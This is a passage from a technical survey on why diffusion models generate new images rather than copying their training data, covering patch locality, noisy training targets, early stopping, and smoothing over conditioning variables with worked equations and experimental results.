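The training data help explain why a network whose receptive field covers the whole image would learn a local rule. A 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values. If two patches differ by 0.7 in a typical value, then at σ = 0.3 the correct one gets about e⁷³ times as much weight as the other. A small patch is therefore usually enough to identify the training image, and a local rule has almost the same training loss as the exact denoiser. The two differ during sampling, when parts of the picture resemble different training images. At every noise level below about 3, the U-Net's output during sampling was closer to the patch-based estimates than to the exact denoiser's.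 This fits the finding that networks match the exact score near the training images and depart from it along sampling paths.

Niedoba and colleagues also directly compared locality and smoothing. They built a sampler that averages the estimates from overlapping patches, and started it and several other samplers from the same 1,000 noise images. They used a network trained to detect copied images to score how closely each sampler's images resembled those from the trained networks.

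| Sampler | Similarity to the trained networks' pictures |
|---|---|
| Overlapping patches | 0.55 |
| Exact denoiser | 0.34 |
| Denoiser for a Gaussian fitted to the data | 0.34 |
| Smoothed score of Scarvelis and colleagues | 0.23 |

The smoothed score did worse than plain copying. The comparison somewhat favours patches, because the team shaped them using the responses of one of the trained networks. It also tests only smoothing equal in all directions of pixel space, which had already produced blurred pictures in experiments without networks. The patch sampler's pictures had the right composition, but small errors in the middle of sampling built up into visible flaws.

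### Where local rules fail

Some patterns need agreement over long distances. In a brick wall, for example, each row of pixels has to keep its place between the mortar lines along its whole length. *Infinite Worlds from One Example* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studies generators that must build a large map in which every small window also occurs in one example. It proves that a rule cannot satisfy such constraints exactly while also matching the example's statistics if it treats every position alike and uses only nearby independent noise.

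For windows of 3 by 3 cells, the share of forbidden windows is at least (1 − s)/(2r + 4), where r is the distance over which noise affects the rule's output and s is the share of the most common type of row. With three equally common types and r = 8, which corresponds to a 17 by 17 patch, at least 3.3% of windows are forbidden. Twenty sampling steps increase r to 160 and lower the minimum to 0.2%. The result applies to convolutional diffusion models without padding. One of these models, trained on 12 such examples, produced no valid maps from independent noise, even after repairs. With extra information about rows or position, it produced valid maps for eight of the examples.

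A generator that gets long-distance structure right must therefore use something beyond a local rule, such as attention or padding that reveals position. Smoothing whole images wouldn't produce this structure either, since averaging two walls with different rows gives a blur.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch formula to models that generate grids of symbols instead of continuous pixel values. If each symbol has K possible values, a patch of width w has K^(w²) possible versions. For w = 3, that is 512 when K = 2 but about 5 × 10²¹ when K = 256, which no dataset could cover. The paper accordingly finds that locality explains less when the dataset is small and K or w is large. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) uses the patch formula as the starting point for a simplified theory, in which the training data would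 enter only through a few parameters.

### Noise in the training target

During training, a network's target for each noisy input is the clean image that input was made from, which matches the exact denoiser's output only on average. Vastola (2025), in *Generalization through variance*, argues that the randomness of these targets makes diffusion models generalise.

The target is most random in the gaps between training examples. If the training points are −1 and +1, the target is one of these two numbers, and its variance given the noisy point x is 1 − tanh²(x/σ²). At σ = 0.5, the variance is 1 at the midpoint, 0.07 at x = 0.5 and 0.001 at the training points. A network trained on a limited number of noisy examples therefore makes its largest errors in the gaps.

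Vastola calculated that, averaged over many networks each trained on different random draws, the outputs behave like those of the exact sampler with random kicks added along the way. The kicks are strongest between training examples. For the simple models he could solve, their size depends on the ratio of model features to noisy training examples. If the number of noisy examples grows while the model stays the same size, the kicks disappear and the sampler copies the training data again. When the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the kicks act mainly along it.

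He averaged 100 such models trained on the points −1, 0 and 1. They filled the gaps between the points more when the ratio was larger and when sampling stopped at a higher noise level. With four points at the corners of a square, the samples formed either a square or a cross, depending on the model's features and the square's orientation, so the noise adds to the model's own biases. On its own, the noise can make the gaps emptier, because it makes points leave them sooner.

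Bertrand and colleagues tested whether noisy targets drive generalisation by training image models on less noisy ones. For each noisy example, they replaced the single clean image with a weighted average over M training images, using the softmax weights of the exact denoiser. The M images always included the one used to make the noisy example, which keeps the target correct on average. They trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with M = 128, 256 and 1,000. If noisy targets drove generalisation, the less noisy targets should have made the networks generalise worse. Instead, the FID improved slightly as M grew, on both training and test images.

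Bertrand and colleagues judged these models by FID, which is a weakness of the test because FID can miss copying. In another of their experiments, a network trained on 1,000 images had a low FID on test images even though it copied its training set. Counting copies at each M would have been stronger evidence. Averaging over 1,000 of 50,000 images also leaves some noise in the target.

The disagreement comes mostly from the number of dimensions. On a line or in a plane, noised training points often land in the gaps, where the target is random. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary target nearly matches the exact one once σ is below about 4. Noise in the target can fill gaps in small examples such as Vastola's, but it is unlikely to be the main source of new images.

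Bertrand and colleagues also tested when during sampling a picture becomes new. For 256 starting noises, they had a sampler follow the exact velocity up to a time τ and then switch to a trained network. When the switch came at τ = 0.2 (σ = 4) or earlier, the pictures were as far from the training images as those from the network alone. When it came at τ = 0.4 (σ = 1.5) or later, the result was almost the same as the training image copied by the exact velocity. To produce a new picture, a sampler therefore has to leave the path to a training image while noise still hides much of the picture.

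Departures from the exact score at the very low noise levels in Chen's theorem are still necessary, but they come too late to create a new picture if the sampler has followed the exact velocity until then.

### Stopping before copying begins

Limited training time explains why a network that could copy its training set has not yet done so. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale CelebA faces and tracked the networks during training. They counted a generated sample as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

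With a network of four million parameters, sample quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The network began copying training images after roughly 300 steps per image, which is about 150,000 steps for 512 images and 1.2 million for 4,096. The period in which it makes good new faces grows linearly with the size of the training set, and there is no such period below about 330 images. Wider networks reached both points sooner, by the same factor.

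Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether a larger training set delays copying because the network sees each image less often. They used the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the size of the training set, which rules out that explanation.

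They derived the same two times for a simple network in which only the last layer learns, trained on Gaussian data. When this network is large enough to copy its training data, it behaves like the very wide networks that Urfin and colleagues studied. It learns the overall shape of the data in a time that doesn't depend on the number of training examples, and the details of individual examples in a time proportional to that number.

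Because of spectral bias, a network first learns the smooth part of the empirical score, which corresponds to the overall shape of the data. Limited training time is therefore a cause of smoothness rather than a competing explanation for generalisation.

The figure of 300 steps per image does not apply to other settings. With 512 images per step, it amounts to about 150,000 passes through the training set, but the cat network of Zhou and colleagues was already copying after at most 2,600. Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum. On artificial data, they found that Adam, the optimiser most developers use, reaches both points in far fewer steps. They also expect a third regime, with so many training images that the network cannot represent the empirical score however long it trains. In their simple model, this regime begins when training images outnumber hidden units.

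### Observations that would separate smoothness from locality

Measuring how smooth a network is cannot separate smoothness from locality as explanations, because a denoiser restricted to patches is also smoother. Chen's fully connected networks generated points between their training examples although their inputs had no patches, so smoothness can produce new points without locality. For images, a comparison by Niedoba and colleagues favours patches over smoothing that is equal in all directions.

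A sharper test would be to rearrange the pixels of every training image in the same random order. This would leave all distances between images unchanged, so smoothing the score over whole images would give the same samples, rearranged in the same way. But neighbouring pixels would no longer be related, so a convolutional network's patches would no longer capture local structure. Comparing how often the network copies training images when trained on the original and rearranged data would show how much of its novelty depends on locality. None of the studies discussed here ran this test.

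Another test would be to train a network on only two images, one all black and one all white. Smoothing over whole images predicts uniform greys, while the patch formula predicts black-and-white patterns. Kamb and Ganguli generated the patterns from the formula but did not report training a network on these two images.

Both explanations could also hold, with networks smoothing between patches. The patch formula predicts that each finished pixel equals a pixel from the training set, whereas smoothing would produce blends of similar patches. One could add smoothing to the patch formula and check whether it then predicts a network's pictures better from the same noise. None of these studies has tried this, so it is unknown whether smoothing accounts for any of the 5 to 10% of pixel variation that the formula does not explain on CIFAR-10, or the 23% it does not explain in the network with attention.

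## Theory: smoothness in the conditioning variable

Most diffusion models in everyday use receive a conditioning variable, z, along with the noise. For an image generator, z might be a text prompt describing what to draw, and for a robot's control model, it might be sensor readings showing where the robot and its surroundings are. A network can be biased towards smoothness in z as well as in the noisy point x.

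The sampler updates x at every step but keeps z fixed. Smoothing over x therefore changes the path a point takes within one sampling process, while smoothing over z mixes the processes for different values of z, which should stay separate.

An unconditional model has to fit the empirical score imperfectly to produce anything new. A conditional model can fit the exact velocity field for every training condition, and so copy the training examples, but still be given new conditions for which the training loss does not specify a velocity field. For example, a robot trained with a block in ten positions may encounter the block in an eleventh. The velocity field the network produces for that position depends on its biases.

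### The smoothest field through the known conditions

*Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* (Pfrommer, Dou et al., 2025) assumes that the network fits the exact velocity field at every training condition, and that training finds the field with the least curvature in z among all those that do so. Curvature is measured by the integral of the squared second derivative. In the theorem, z is a single number that takes N different values, z₁ to z_N, in the training set.

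At any fixed x and noise level σ, the problem is to draw the smoothest possible curve through N given values. Calculus gives a classical answer, the cubic spline. The fourth derivative of the curve has to be zero between neighbouring conditions, so each piece is a cubic polynomial, and the pieces join with matching slopes and curvatures. The values on the curve depend linearly on the values it passes through, which gives

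$$v(x,z;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(z)\,v^*(x,z_i;\sigma).$$

Here v* is the exact velocity field for a known condition. The weights p_i depend on the requested condition z and on where the known conditions lie, but not on the noisy point x. With only two known conditions, 0 and 1, the spline is a straight line and the field is (1 − z)·v*(x, 0; σ) + z·v*(x, 1; σ).

With more conditions, some weights can be negative. If the known conditions are 0, 1 and 2, the weights for a request at 0.5 are about 0.41, 0.69 and −0.09, so the field points slightly away from where condition 2 would lead. If the outputs for the three conditions are Gaussian with equal spread and means of 0, 0 and 1, the model produces outputs with a mean of about −0.09, just outside the range of the known means.

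### Conditions spread evenly over a range

When the training conditions fill a range, the training loss has a single best field for all of them, and there is no gap to fill. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore add the smoothness preference to the loss, as λ times the average squared second derivative in z. They prove that, if the conditions are uniformly distributed, the best field is the exact one with its rapid variation in z filtered out. A wave of frequency ξ in the condition keeps only a fraction

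$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda\|\xi\|^4}$$

of its height, with ξ in radians per unit of z. At the frequency where λ‖ξ‖⁴ = 1, half the height remains. At twice that frequency only 6% remains, and at half of it 94%.

Filtering out high frequencies amounts to averaging over neighbouring conditions. For a single-number condition, the averaging width is proportional to λ^(1/4), so a penalty sixteen times as strong doubles the width. The weights are largest at the requested condition and fade with distance, dipping to about −4% of their peak before they vanish. As λ goes to zero, the average narrows until it returns the exact field.

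The proof has a gap. It minimises the loss separately at each noisy point x, so it should weight each condition by how many of its noisy training examples lie near x. Pfrommer and colleagues give every condition the same weight because the conditions are uniformly distributed. But at low noise, a condition whose outputs lie far from x has almost no noisy examples near it. The formula is a good approximation at high noise, where the noised outputs of neighbouring conditions overlap almost completely, but it can fail at low noise.

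### Self-guidance

Pfrommer and colleagues use the term self-guidance for the combination of velocity fields from other conditions, after classifier-free guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes a method that randomly blanks out the condition for some training examples, so one network learns both a conditional and an unconditional score. The sampler then follows a linear combination of them, typically (1 + w) times the conditional score minus w times the unconditional one. In self-guidance, a smooth network produces such a combination without a developer choosing it.

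A combination of scores is usually not the score of a denoising process, meaning one in which the distribution at every noise level is the same clean distribution with more or less noise added. The reason is that the rule for adding noise is not linear in the score. Gaussian noise spreads a density p like heat, so ∂p/∂σ = σ∇²p. For the logarithm, this becomes

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial\sigma}=\sigma\left(\nabla^2\log p+\|\nabla\log p\|^2\right).$$

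The last term squares the score, and the square of an average is not the average of the squares. Giving the scores s₀ and s₁ of two conditions the weights 1 − w and w leaves an error of

$$\sigma\,w(1-w)\,\|s_0-s_1\|^2.$$

In *Characteristic Guidance*, Zheng and Lan (2023) attribute the flaws of strong classifier-free guidance to this nonlinearity. They keep the linear combination but evaluate the two networks at slightly shifted points, which removes the error completely when the data are Gaussian.

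The error does no harm if it is the same at every x, because it then changes only the total probability, which normalisation restores. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, prove this and give a general formula for the density that the deterministic sampler produces. This density is the product of the two clean densities, each raised to the power of its weight, times a correction that accumulates the squared difference between the scores along the sampling path.

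When two Gaussians have the same variance, their scores differ by the same amount everywhere, so the combination of the scores describes an ordinary denoising process for a Gaussian with an intermediate mean. Pfrommer and colleagues show that the combination does not describe a denoising process when the variances differ.

For example, suppose two conditions have outputs centred on zero, with variances of 1 and 9, and their scores are mixed equally. The product of the densities, each raised to the power ½, is a Gaussian with variance 1.8. The deterministic sampler instead produces a variance of 3, and the standard sampler, which adds fresh noise, produces about 2.5. With an exact score, the two samplers would agree. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), Bradley and Nakkiran proved in 2024 that the two samplers and the product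 density also disagree with one another under classifier-free guidance.

Smoothing the score over x also breaks the link between noise levels. With self-guidance, the link can break even when the network is exact at every training condition.

### Mixing distributions instead of velocities

*Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also penalises roughness in the condition, but still accounts for how many examples each condition places near x. Finding the best field at a fixed x and σ is then a weighted regression over conditions. The solution is a weighted average of the exact velocities, with weights that depend on x.

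To make this tractable, they assume that the smoothing has a fixed shape. Each requested condition z has a set of non-negative weights W_i(z), summing to one, on the known conditions, and these weights are the same at every x and σ. The dependence on x enters only through p_i(x; σ), the density at x of the noised outputs of condition i. For a finite set of conditions, the field is

$$v(x,z;\sigma)=\frac{\sum_i W_i(z)\,p_i(x;\sigma)\,v^*(x,z_i;\sigma)}{\sum_i W_i(z)\,p_i(x;\sigma)}.$$

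This resembles the exact denoiser for a finite training set, with whole conditions in place of single examples. An ideal model would also learn it if the labels were scrambled so that a sample labelled z came from condition i with probability W_i(z). Such a model would infer from the noisy sample which condition it probably came from, and denoise it accordingly.

The model's output distribution for z is therefore a mixture of the true distributions for the known conditions, with weights W_i(z). The proof uses conservation of probability, which is a linear equation in the density and the flow of probability (density times velocity). Each known condition's density and flow satisfy this equation, so their averages with weights W_i do too. Dividing the average flow by the average density gives the velocity above.

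Adding noise to a mixture gives the mixture of the noised distributions, so the sampler here follows a true denoising process, and the deterministic and noisy samplers should produce the same distribution. If the velocities are instead combined with fixed weights, the two samplers should generally disagree, as they do in the trained networks in which Pfrommer and colleagues measured the departure from denoising.

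### What the mean misses becomes spread

Sharma and colleagues derive their main theorem from this mixture. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its parts plus the variance of their means. If neighbouring conditions have different true means, the model's outputs spread across those means, even if each condition has only one correct answer.

Averaged over the training conditions, the theorem states that

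$$\text{variance of the model}\;\ge\;\text{true variance}+(\text{error of the model's mean})^2.$$

For outputs with several numbers, the same holds in every direction. This requires the smoothing to be symmetric, so that condition B influences the output for A as much as A influences the output for B, after allowing for how common each is. The smoothing must also never reverse a pattern. With two equally common conditions, this means that a request for one must not produce output for the other more than half the time.

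To illustrate the theorem, suppose the true mean varies with the condition as a sine wave of height 1, and smoothing shrinks the wave in the model's mean.

| Share of the wave's height that survives | Average squared error of the mean | Average extra variance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 10% | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The variance of the outputs over all conditions stays the same, so any variation the mean no longer follows becomes random spread around it. Light smoothing increases the variance around the mean far more than it distorts the mean, and the two effects are equal only when the wave has vanished. An ordinary regression network that predicts one value per condition would make the same error in the mean but show no spread.

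This is the "conversion" in the title. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right answer, and more data or training would reduce it. Aleatoric variance is true randomness in the answer. Someone who sees only the model's outputs can't tell which of the two causes their spread.

The inequality holds only on average. If a condition has very noisy outputs and the conditions around it have predictable ones, mixing in their lower variance can make its generated outputs less spread out than they should be. The theorem also does not cover conditions absent from the training data, although the mixture formula can still be applied to them once the weights are chosen.

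### Two conditions under both models

Suppose a model has learned two conditions. Condition 0 gives outputs from N(−1, s²), a Gaussian with mean −1 and variance s², and condition 1 gives outputs from N(1, s²). When a user asks for condition ½, the model gives both learned conditions equal weight.

The exact denoisers for the known conditions are

$$D_0=\frac{s^2x-\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2},\qquad D_1=\frac{s^2x+\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

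Averaging the velocity fields is the same as averaging these denoisers. The σ² terms in the numerators cancel, leaving s²x/(s² + σ²), which is the exact denoiser for N(0, s²). The samples therefore form a single peak at 0, and if s is small, either known condition would rarely or never produce values there. At s = 0.2, for example, 0 is five standard deviations from either mean.

Mixing the distributions gives the same two denoisers weights that depend on x. The weight on condition 1 is its share of the density at x, and the result is

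$$D(x;\sigma)=\frac{s^2x+\sigma^2\tanh\!\big(x/(s^2+\sigma^2)\big)}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Half of the samples now come from N(−1, s²) and half from N(1, s²). The resulting distribution has variance s² + 1 and, if s is below 1, two peaks. Both models have mean 0, but their distributions differ.

For s = 0.2 and a noisy point at x = 0.2, the difference develops as follows:

| Noise level σ | Weight on condition 1 when mixing distributions | Denoiser output when mixing velocities | Denoiser output when mixing distributions |
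|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

At high noise the two denoisers are almost identical. As the noise falls, the position of x becomes stronger evidence of which condition it came from. The distribution mixture shifts its weights towards the more probable condition, while the velocity mixture keeps its weights at one half and pulls every sample towards the middle.

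When s = 0, each condition has a single training example, as when every picture has its own caption. The velocity mixture then sends every sample to 0, the average of the two examples. The distribution mixture becomes the exact denoiser for the training set {−1, +1}, so it copies one example or the other even though the condition is new. The velocity mixture's output is new, but for photographs an average of two examples would be a blur. Photographs need a spread of possible outputs under each condition, so that the two fields can lead to an image that is plausible under both conditions.

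The right answer depends on the task. If z is a dial setting and the output is a pointer's position, the correct output for a setting halfway between −1 and +1 is 0, and the mixture's extra variance of 1 is entirely error. If −1 and +1 stand for passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, an output of 0 means a collision, so the two-peaked mixture is better.

*Extended Flow Matching* (Isobe, Koyama and colleagues, 2024) builds a third kind of interpolation into training. The method penalises how much the output distribution moves as the condition changes. It pairs samples from the known conditions so that the total movement is small, then moves each sample gradually from one condition to the other. With two known conditions and straight-line movement, the example above again gives N(0, s²).

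The three approaches give different results when the conditions differ in spread. For the two Gaussians with variances of 1 and 9, halfway between the conditions, moving the samples gives a variance of 4, mixing the velocities gives 3 with the deterministic sampler, and mixing the distributions gives 5.

Isobe and colleagues designed their method for data with a hidden structure. In their illustration, each condition has an inner and an outer cluster. As the condition changes, an ordinary conditional model may move samples from the inner cluster to the outer one, whereas the penalty keeps the clusters separate. A model can therefore fit every known condition and still connect them in a way its user would find wrong.

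### When the weights should depend on the noisy sample

The two models can be limits of a single one. Replace the penalty on the second derivative with one on the first, λ∫(∂v/∂z)²dz, and consider the same two conditions at a fixed x and σ. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the densities at x of noisy training examples from each condition. The best field at condition ½ is (1 − w)·v*(x, 0; σ) + w·v*(x, 1; σ), with

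$$w=\frac{\tfrac12+\lambda/\rho_0}{1+\lambda/\rho_0+\lambda/\rho_1}.$$

If both densities are much larger than λ, the network fits both conditions closely at x, and w is ½, which gives the velocity mixture. If both are much smaller than λ, w approaches ρ₁/(ρ₀ + ρ₁), which gives the distribution mixture.

A typical sampling run can pass from one regime to the other. With s = 0.2, λ = 0.001 and x = 0.5, w is 0.501 at σ = 2 and 0.9997 at σ = 0.2. At the lower noise level, training examples with condition 0 almost never fall near x = 0.5, so the network has almost nothing to fit there for that condition and follows condition 1.

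Fixed weights are therefore most plausible at high noise, and when the outputs of different conditions overlap heavily or the network has fitted each condition even at rare noisy points. The last requirement is hard to meet because, as Song and colleagues found, image networks match the exact score mainly on inputs like those sampled in training. The theorem for a finite set of conditions assumes an exact fit at every x. With two conditions, a second-derivative penalty of any strength preserves that fit, because linear interpolation between the two fields has no curvature.

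Sample-dependent weights are more plausible for networks that have not resolved the differences between neighbouring conditions. This happens when training stops early, the network is small or the true answer changes rapidly with the condition. Sharma and colleagues restrict their claims to this underfitting regime. Their penalty is an idealised stand-in for a network's bias, and the theorem doesn't apply to arbitrary neural network training.

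Their assumption of a fixed smoothing shape also has limits. It uses non-negative weights, which suit a first-derivative penalty, but the second-derivative penalty of Pfrommer and colleagues produces some slightly negative weights. They expect the assumption to hold when the noised outputs look similar across the smoothing width. This requires the change in the true mean over that width to be much smaller than √(s² + σ²), the standard deviation of the noised outputs. In the example with peaks at −1 and +1, this holds at high noise but fails at low noise, where the two peaks separate. The assumption is therefore least justified at the noise levels where the mixture's predictions differ most from those of fixed weights.

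Sharma and colleagues tested the assumption on small trained networks. Each output was a single number with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true mean was the sum of a slow sine wave and another with five times its frequency. For networks stopped after 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 training steps, they searched for one set of weights that reproduced the learned velocity field at every noise level. The fit was close over much of the sampling path and worse near the end. The final distributions still looked very similar, probably because the sampler has little time left to move a point once the noise is almost gone.

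This shows that a mixture can describe an underfitted network on a simple task, even where the argument for the assumption breaks down. But the weights were fitted to the networks being described, so the test doesn't show that the weights can be predicted in advance. It is also weak evidence about images, where the neighbouring conditions might be captions with no natural distance between them.

### Past the last known condition

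The two models differ most for conditions outside the training range. A spline with the least possible curvature continues in a straight line beyond its last point, because a straight line has no curvature. If the known conditions are 0 and 1, the field for condition 2 is twice the field for condition 1 minus the field for condition 0. This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with w = 1, with condition 0 in place of the unconditional model.

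For outputs from N(−1, s²) and N(1, s²), the result continues the trend to N(3, s²). At condition 10 the mean would be 19, and the theory sets no limit on how far the trend continues. This extrapolation is perfect if the trend in the data is truly linear, but the model extrapolates linearly even if it isn't.

Extrapolation is less sensible when the conditions have different spreads. With variances of 1 for condition 0 and 9 for condition 1, the combined score for condition 2 points away from the centre everywhere once σ falls below about 2.6, and no probability distribution has such a score at σ = 0. The deterministic sampler still finishes, and the standard deviations for conditions 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 3 and 9.

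These predictions depend on penalising the second derivative. If the first derivative were penalised instead, the continuation with the smallest penalty would be constant, and the model would respond to every condition beyond 1 as if it were condition 1. Both continuations fit the training data equally well, so the data cannot be used to choose between them. Pfrommer and colleagues' result for uniformly spread conditions does not help here, because it applies only inside the training range.

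A mixture of distributions cannot extrapolate, because its weights are non-negative and sum to one. The model can only return outputs that some known condition already produces, and its mean stays within the range of the known means. In the example, condition 2 would give a mixture of N(−1, s²) and N(1, s²), probably dominated by the nearer one. The theorem of Sharma and colleagues does not determine the weights in this case, because it defines them only for conditions that occur in training.

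## Experiments on conditional models

If a network mixes the velocities of known conditions, its sampler should leave any true denoising path, and Pfrommer and colleagues measured this departure. If it mixes their distributions, its outputs should vary too much, and Sharma and colleagues measured the extra variance. Most of these measurements use conditions inside the training range, and they show how networks blur neighbouring conditions together. Other groups have used simple drawn shapes and scenes to test more directly whether a network generates the right output for a new condition.

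### Schedule deviation

Schedule deviation compares a model's sampling path with the path that its own outputs imply. Take the outputs that the model generates for a condition z and add noise to them. Their distributions at each noise level, q_σ, form the path that a true denoiser of those outputs would follow. Let v* be the exact velocity for this ideal path and v the network's velocity. The schedule deviation at noise level σ is

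$$\mathrm{SD}(z;\sigma)=\mathbb E_{x\sim q_\sigma}\Big|\nabla\!\cdot(v-v^*)+(v-v^*)\cdot\nabla\log q_\sigma\Big| .$$

The expression between the bars is the relative rate at which the velocity difference changes the density of points around x. A difference that moves points without changing their density counts as zero. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the total over all noise levels is an upper bound on the average total variation distance between the model's path and the ideal one.

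The measure detects a mismatch between the sampler's intermediate points and its outputs after noise is added back. For example, when the model uses the equally weighted average of the scores of two Gaussians with variances 1 and 9, the deterministic sampler's outputs have a variance of 3. Adding noise of level σ = 1.73 to those outputs raises the variance to 6, but the sampler's intermediate points at that noise level have a variance of 6.9.

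The measure can be computed without the training data or the true distribution. But it doesn't detect wrong outputs, because a model that generates the wrong pictures has zero deviation if it denoises them consistently.

To estimate it, Pfrommer and colleagues generate one output for z and add noise to get a point x. They then generate 128 more outputs for the same z, treat them as a small training set, and compute v* from the softmax formula for the exact denoiser. Comparing v* with the network's velocity at x gives one estimate, and they average many of these. The divergence (the term with ∇·) takes a lot of computation, so they estimate it from one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. For handwritten digits, measuring one trained network still took hours, longer than training it.

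### More data and larger networks do not remove the deviation

The experiments used networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and paths through a fixed maze to its centre. For the images, the condition was a pair of coordinates from t-SNE, a method that places similar images close together on a plane. These coordinates stood in for the text embeddings that image generators use. For the maze, the condition was the starting point. From some starting points, several routes are almost equally short, so there are several distinct correct paths.

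Deviation appeared in all three datasets. For digits, it persisted as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 images, and more data sometimes increased it. Larger networks deviated slightly less, with diminishing gains. Deviation also differed strongly between digits, although the dataset contains similar numbers of each.

The standard samplers DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which is deterministic as used here, tended to produce different distributions where schedule deviation was high. Pfrommer and colleagues found that the Wasserstein distance between 128 samples from each correlated strongly with schedule deviation across conditions. A sampler by Permenter and Yuan gave similar results.

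The small number of samples weakens this evidence. At low noise, a velocity computed from 128 outputs points towards one of them, even if the model's outputs vary continuously. Even a perfect denoiser would therefore show some deviation, and it would show more for conditions with more varied outputs. The Wasserstein distance has a similar bias, because two batches of 128 samples from the same distribution are further apart when that distribution is broad. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how varied the outputs are for each condition. Comparing two batches from the same sampler would show how large this part is. The samplers also took only 64 steps, so some of their disagreement may come from the step size.

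The results for CelebA faces were inconclusive. The networks received a t-SNE embedding of 40 facial attributes and trained on 50,000 to 160,000 pictures. The deviation again changed little with more data, but it did not correlate with the distance between samplers. The team had left out the divergence term because of memory limits, so they measured a different quantity than before. They also suggest that the faces cover the conditions too evenly, and have too many dimensions, for a pattern to appear.

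A small artificial dataset avoids the sampling problem, because its outputs are single numbers and the team used 2,000 samples instead of 128. Condition 0 gives outputs near −1, and condition 1 gives outputs near 0 or near 1. For the conditions in between, a network trained on these two generated much the same outputs as a linear interpolation between their velocity fields. Both had almost no deviation at conditions 0 and 1 but did deviate between them.

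In this mixture, most samples for z = ½ land around −0.5, which neither known condition produces. Nothing corresponds to the outputs near 1 until z is above about ¾. The network has therefore blended the two conditions without preserving the choice of outputs under condition 1. In a second version of the dataset, the conditions were scattered around 0 and 1, and the team replaced the straight line with a curved weighting whose width they set by hand. The agreement in that case is therefore weaker evidence.

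### Extra variance where the mean is wrong

Sharma and colleagues used a target whose true mean is sin(10z) + sin(75z), where the condition z is between 0 and 1. This is hard to learn because it varies quickly with z. They smoothed the velocity field in three ways: by stopping a network's training early, by penalising the slope of the velocity in z, and by replacing the network with kernel ridge regression, whose settings control how smooth the fit is. In all three cases, less smoothing led to a smaller variance in the outputs. The kernel method also smooths over the noisy point x, so it does not isolate the effect of smoothing over z.

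They repeated this with a sudden jump, a narrow bump and a wave whose frequency changes. Across all functions, methods and amounts of smoothing, the excess variance correlated with the squared error of the mean (Pearson correlation 0.85). Some correlation was expected because more smoothing raises both quantities. A sharper test of the theorem is whether the excess variance is at least as large as the squared error, and the points generally lay near or above the line where the two are equal.

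Several methods add a measure of uncertainty to ordinary regression, and Sharma and colleagues compared flow matching with four of them:

- a network that predicts a mean and a variance
- dropout, which switches off random units during prediction
- an ensemble of five networks
- a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution for each weight

For this comparison, they reduced the standard deviation of the noise in the outputs from 0.5 to 0.1, so the target was nearly deterministic. They also chose a point in each method's training where the squared error of the mean was between 0.45 and 0.50. Missing the fast wave completely would give an error of 0.5, so all five methods had learned almost none of it at those points.

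The four other methods spread their predictions around the smoothed mean. The flow model put much of its probability near the crests and troughs, where the true values lie most of the time. A sine wave is within half its amplitude of zero for only a third of its length, whereas a Gaussian with the same variance has 52% of its probability in that range. The theorem about mixtures explains the difference, because a mixture of neighbouring conditions takes its shape from their true outputs.

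### Calibrated on average

A 75% predictive interval is well calibrated if it contains the true value 75% of the time. On the artificial task, the coverage of the flow model's 75%, 90% and 95% intervals stayed close to these levels throughout training, while the coverage of the other methods' intervals did not. The 75% interval of a Gaussian with the same variance as the missing wave would contain 60% of the wave's values, and its 90% interval would contain all of them.

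The mixture may also explain why the model should be calibrated. Suppose the model's output for z is a mixture over conditions near z, and this mixture barely changes between neighbouring conditions. Then the true outputs in that neighbourhood, taken together, have the same distribution as the model's samples, so a 75% interval contains about 75% of them.

This holds only on average over conditions. If a model misses the wave completely, its 75% interval runs from −0.92 to +0.92 times the wave's height. The true value is outside that interval at every crest and trough and inside it everywhere else.

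Sharma and colleagues found similar calibration in three kinds of practical task. In policy evaluation, the model predicts the long-run reward of a simulated robot from its current state and action. In cell perturbation, it predicts a cell's gene activity after a genetic change, an immune signal or a drug. In robot control, it predicts a robot's next eight movements as it pushes a T-shaped block. On validation data, coverage stayed near or above the intended level until the network began to overfit, and then fell.

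During this period, the flow model's prediction sets were smaller than those of split conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set one fixed margin for all inputs. They were about as large as those of a conformal method that adapts its intervals to each input. On the policy tasks, the variance tended to be larger where the prediction was worse.

In the cell experiments, Sharma and colleagues split the data at random by cell, so the validation cells had received treatments that also occurred in training. Coverage on these cells shows that the model captures how cells vary under a known treatment, but not how it would perform on an untested drug.

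A small spread is no reason to trust a prediction outside the training conditions. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) warns that flow matching still gives coherent, low-variance predictions there, as the spline formula does when the known conditions have equal spreads.

### Held-out sizes, positions and angles

Researchers can check a model's output for an unseen condition exactly when the images are drawn shapes. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 22 million parameters on 10,000 small synthetic images per task. The condition was a number, such as a circle's radius in pixels. They then requested values between and beyond the training values and measured the results in the generated images. For comparison, they scored a rule that always returns the nearest training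 value.

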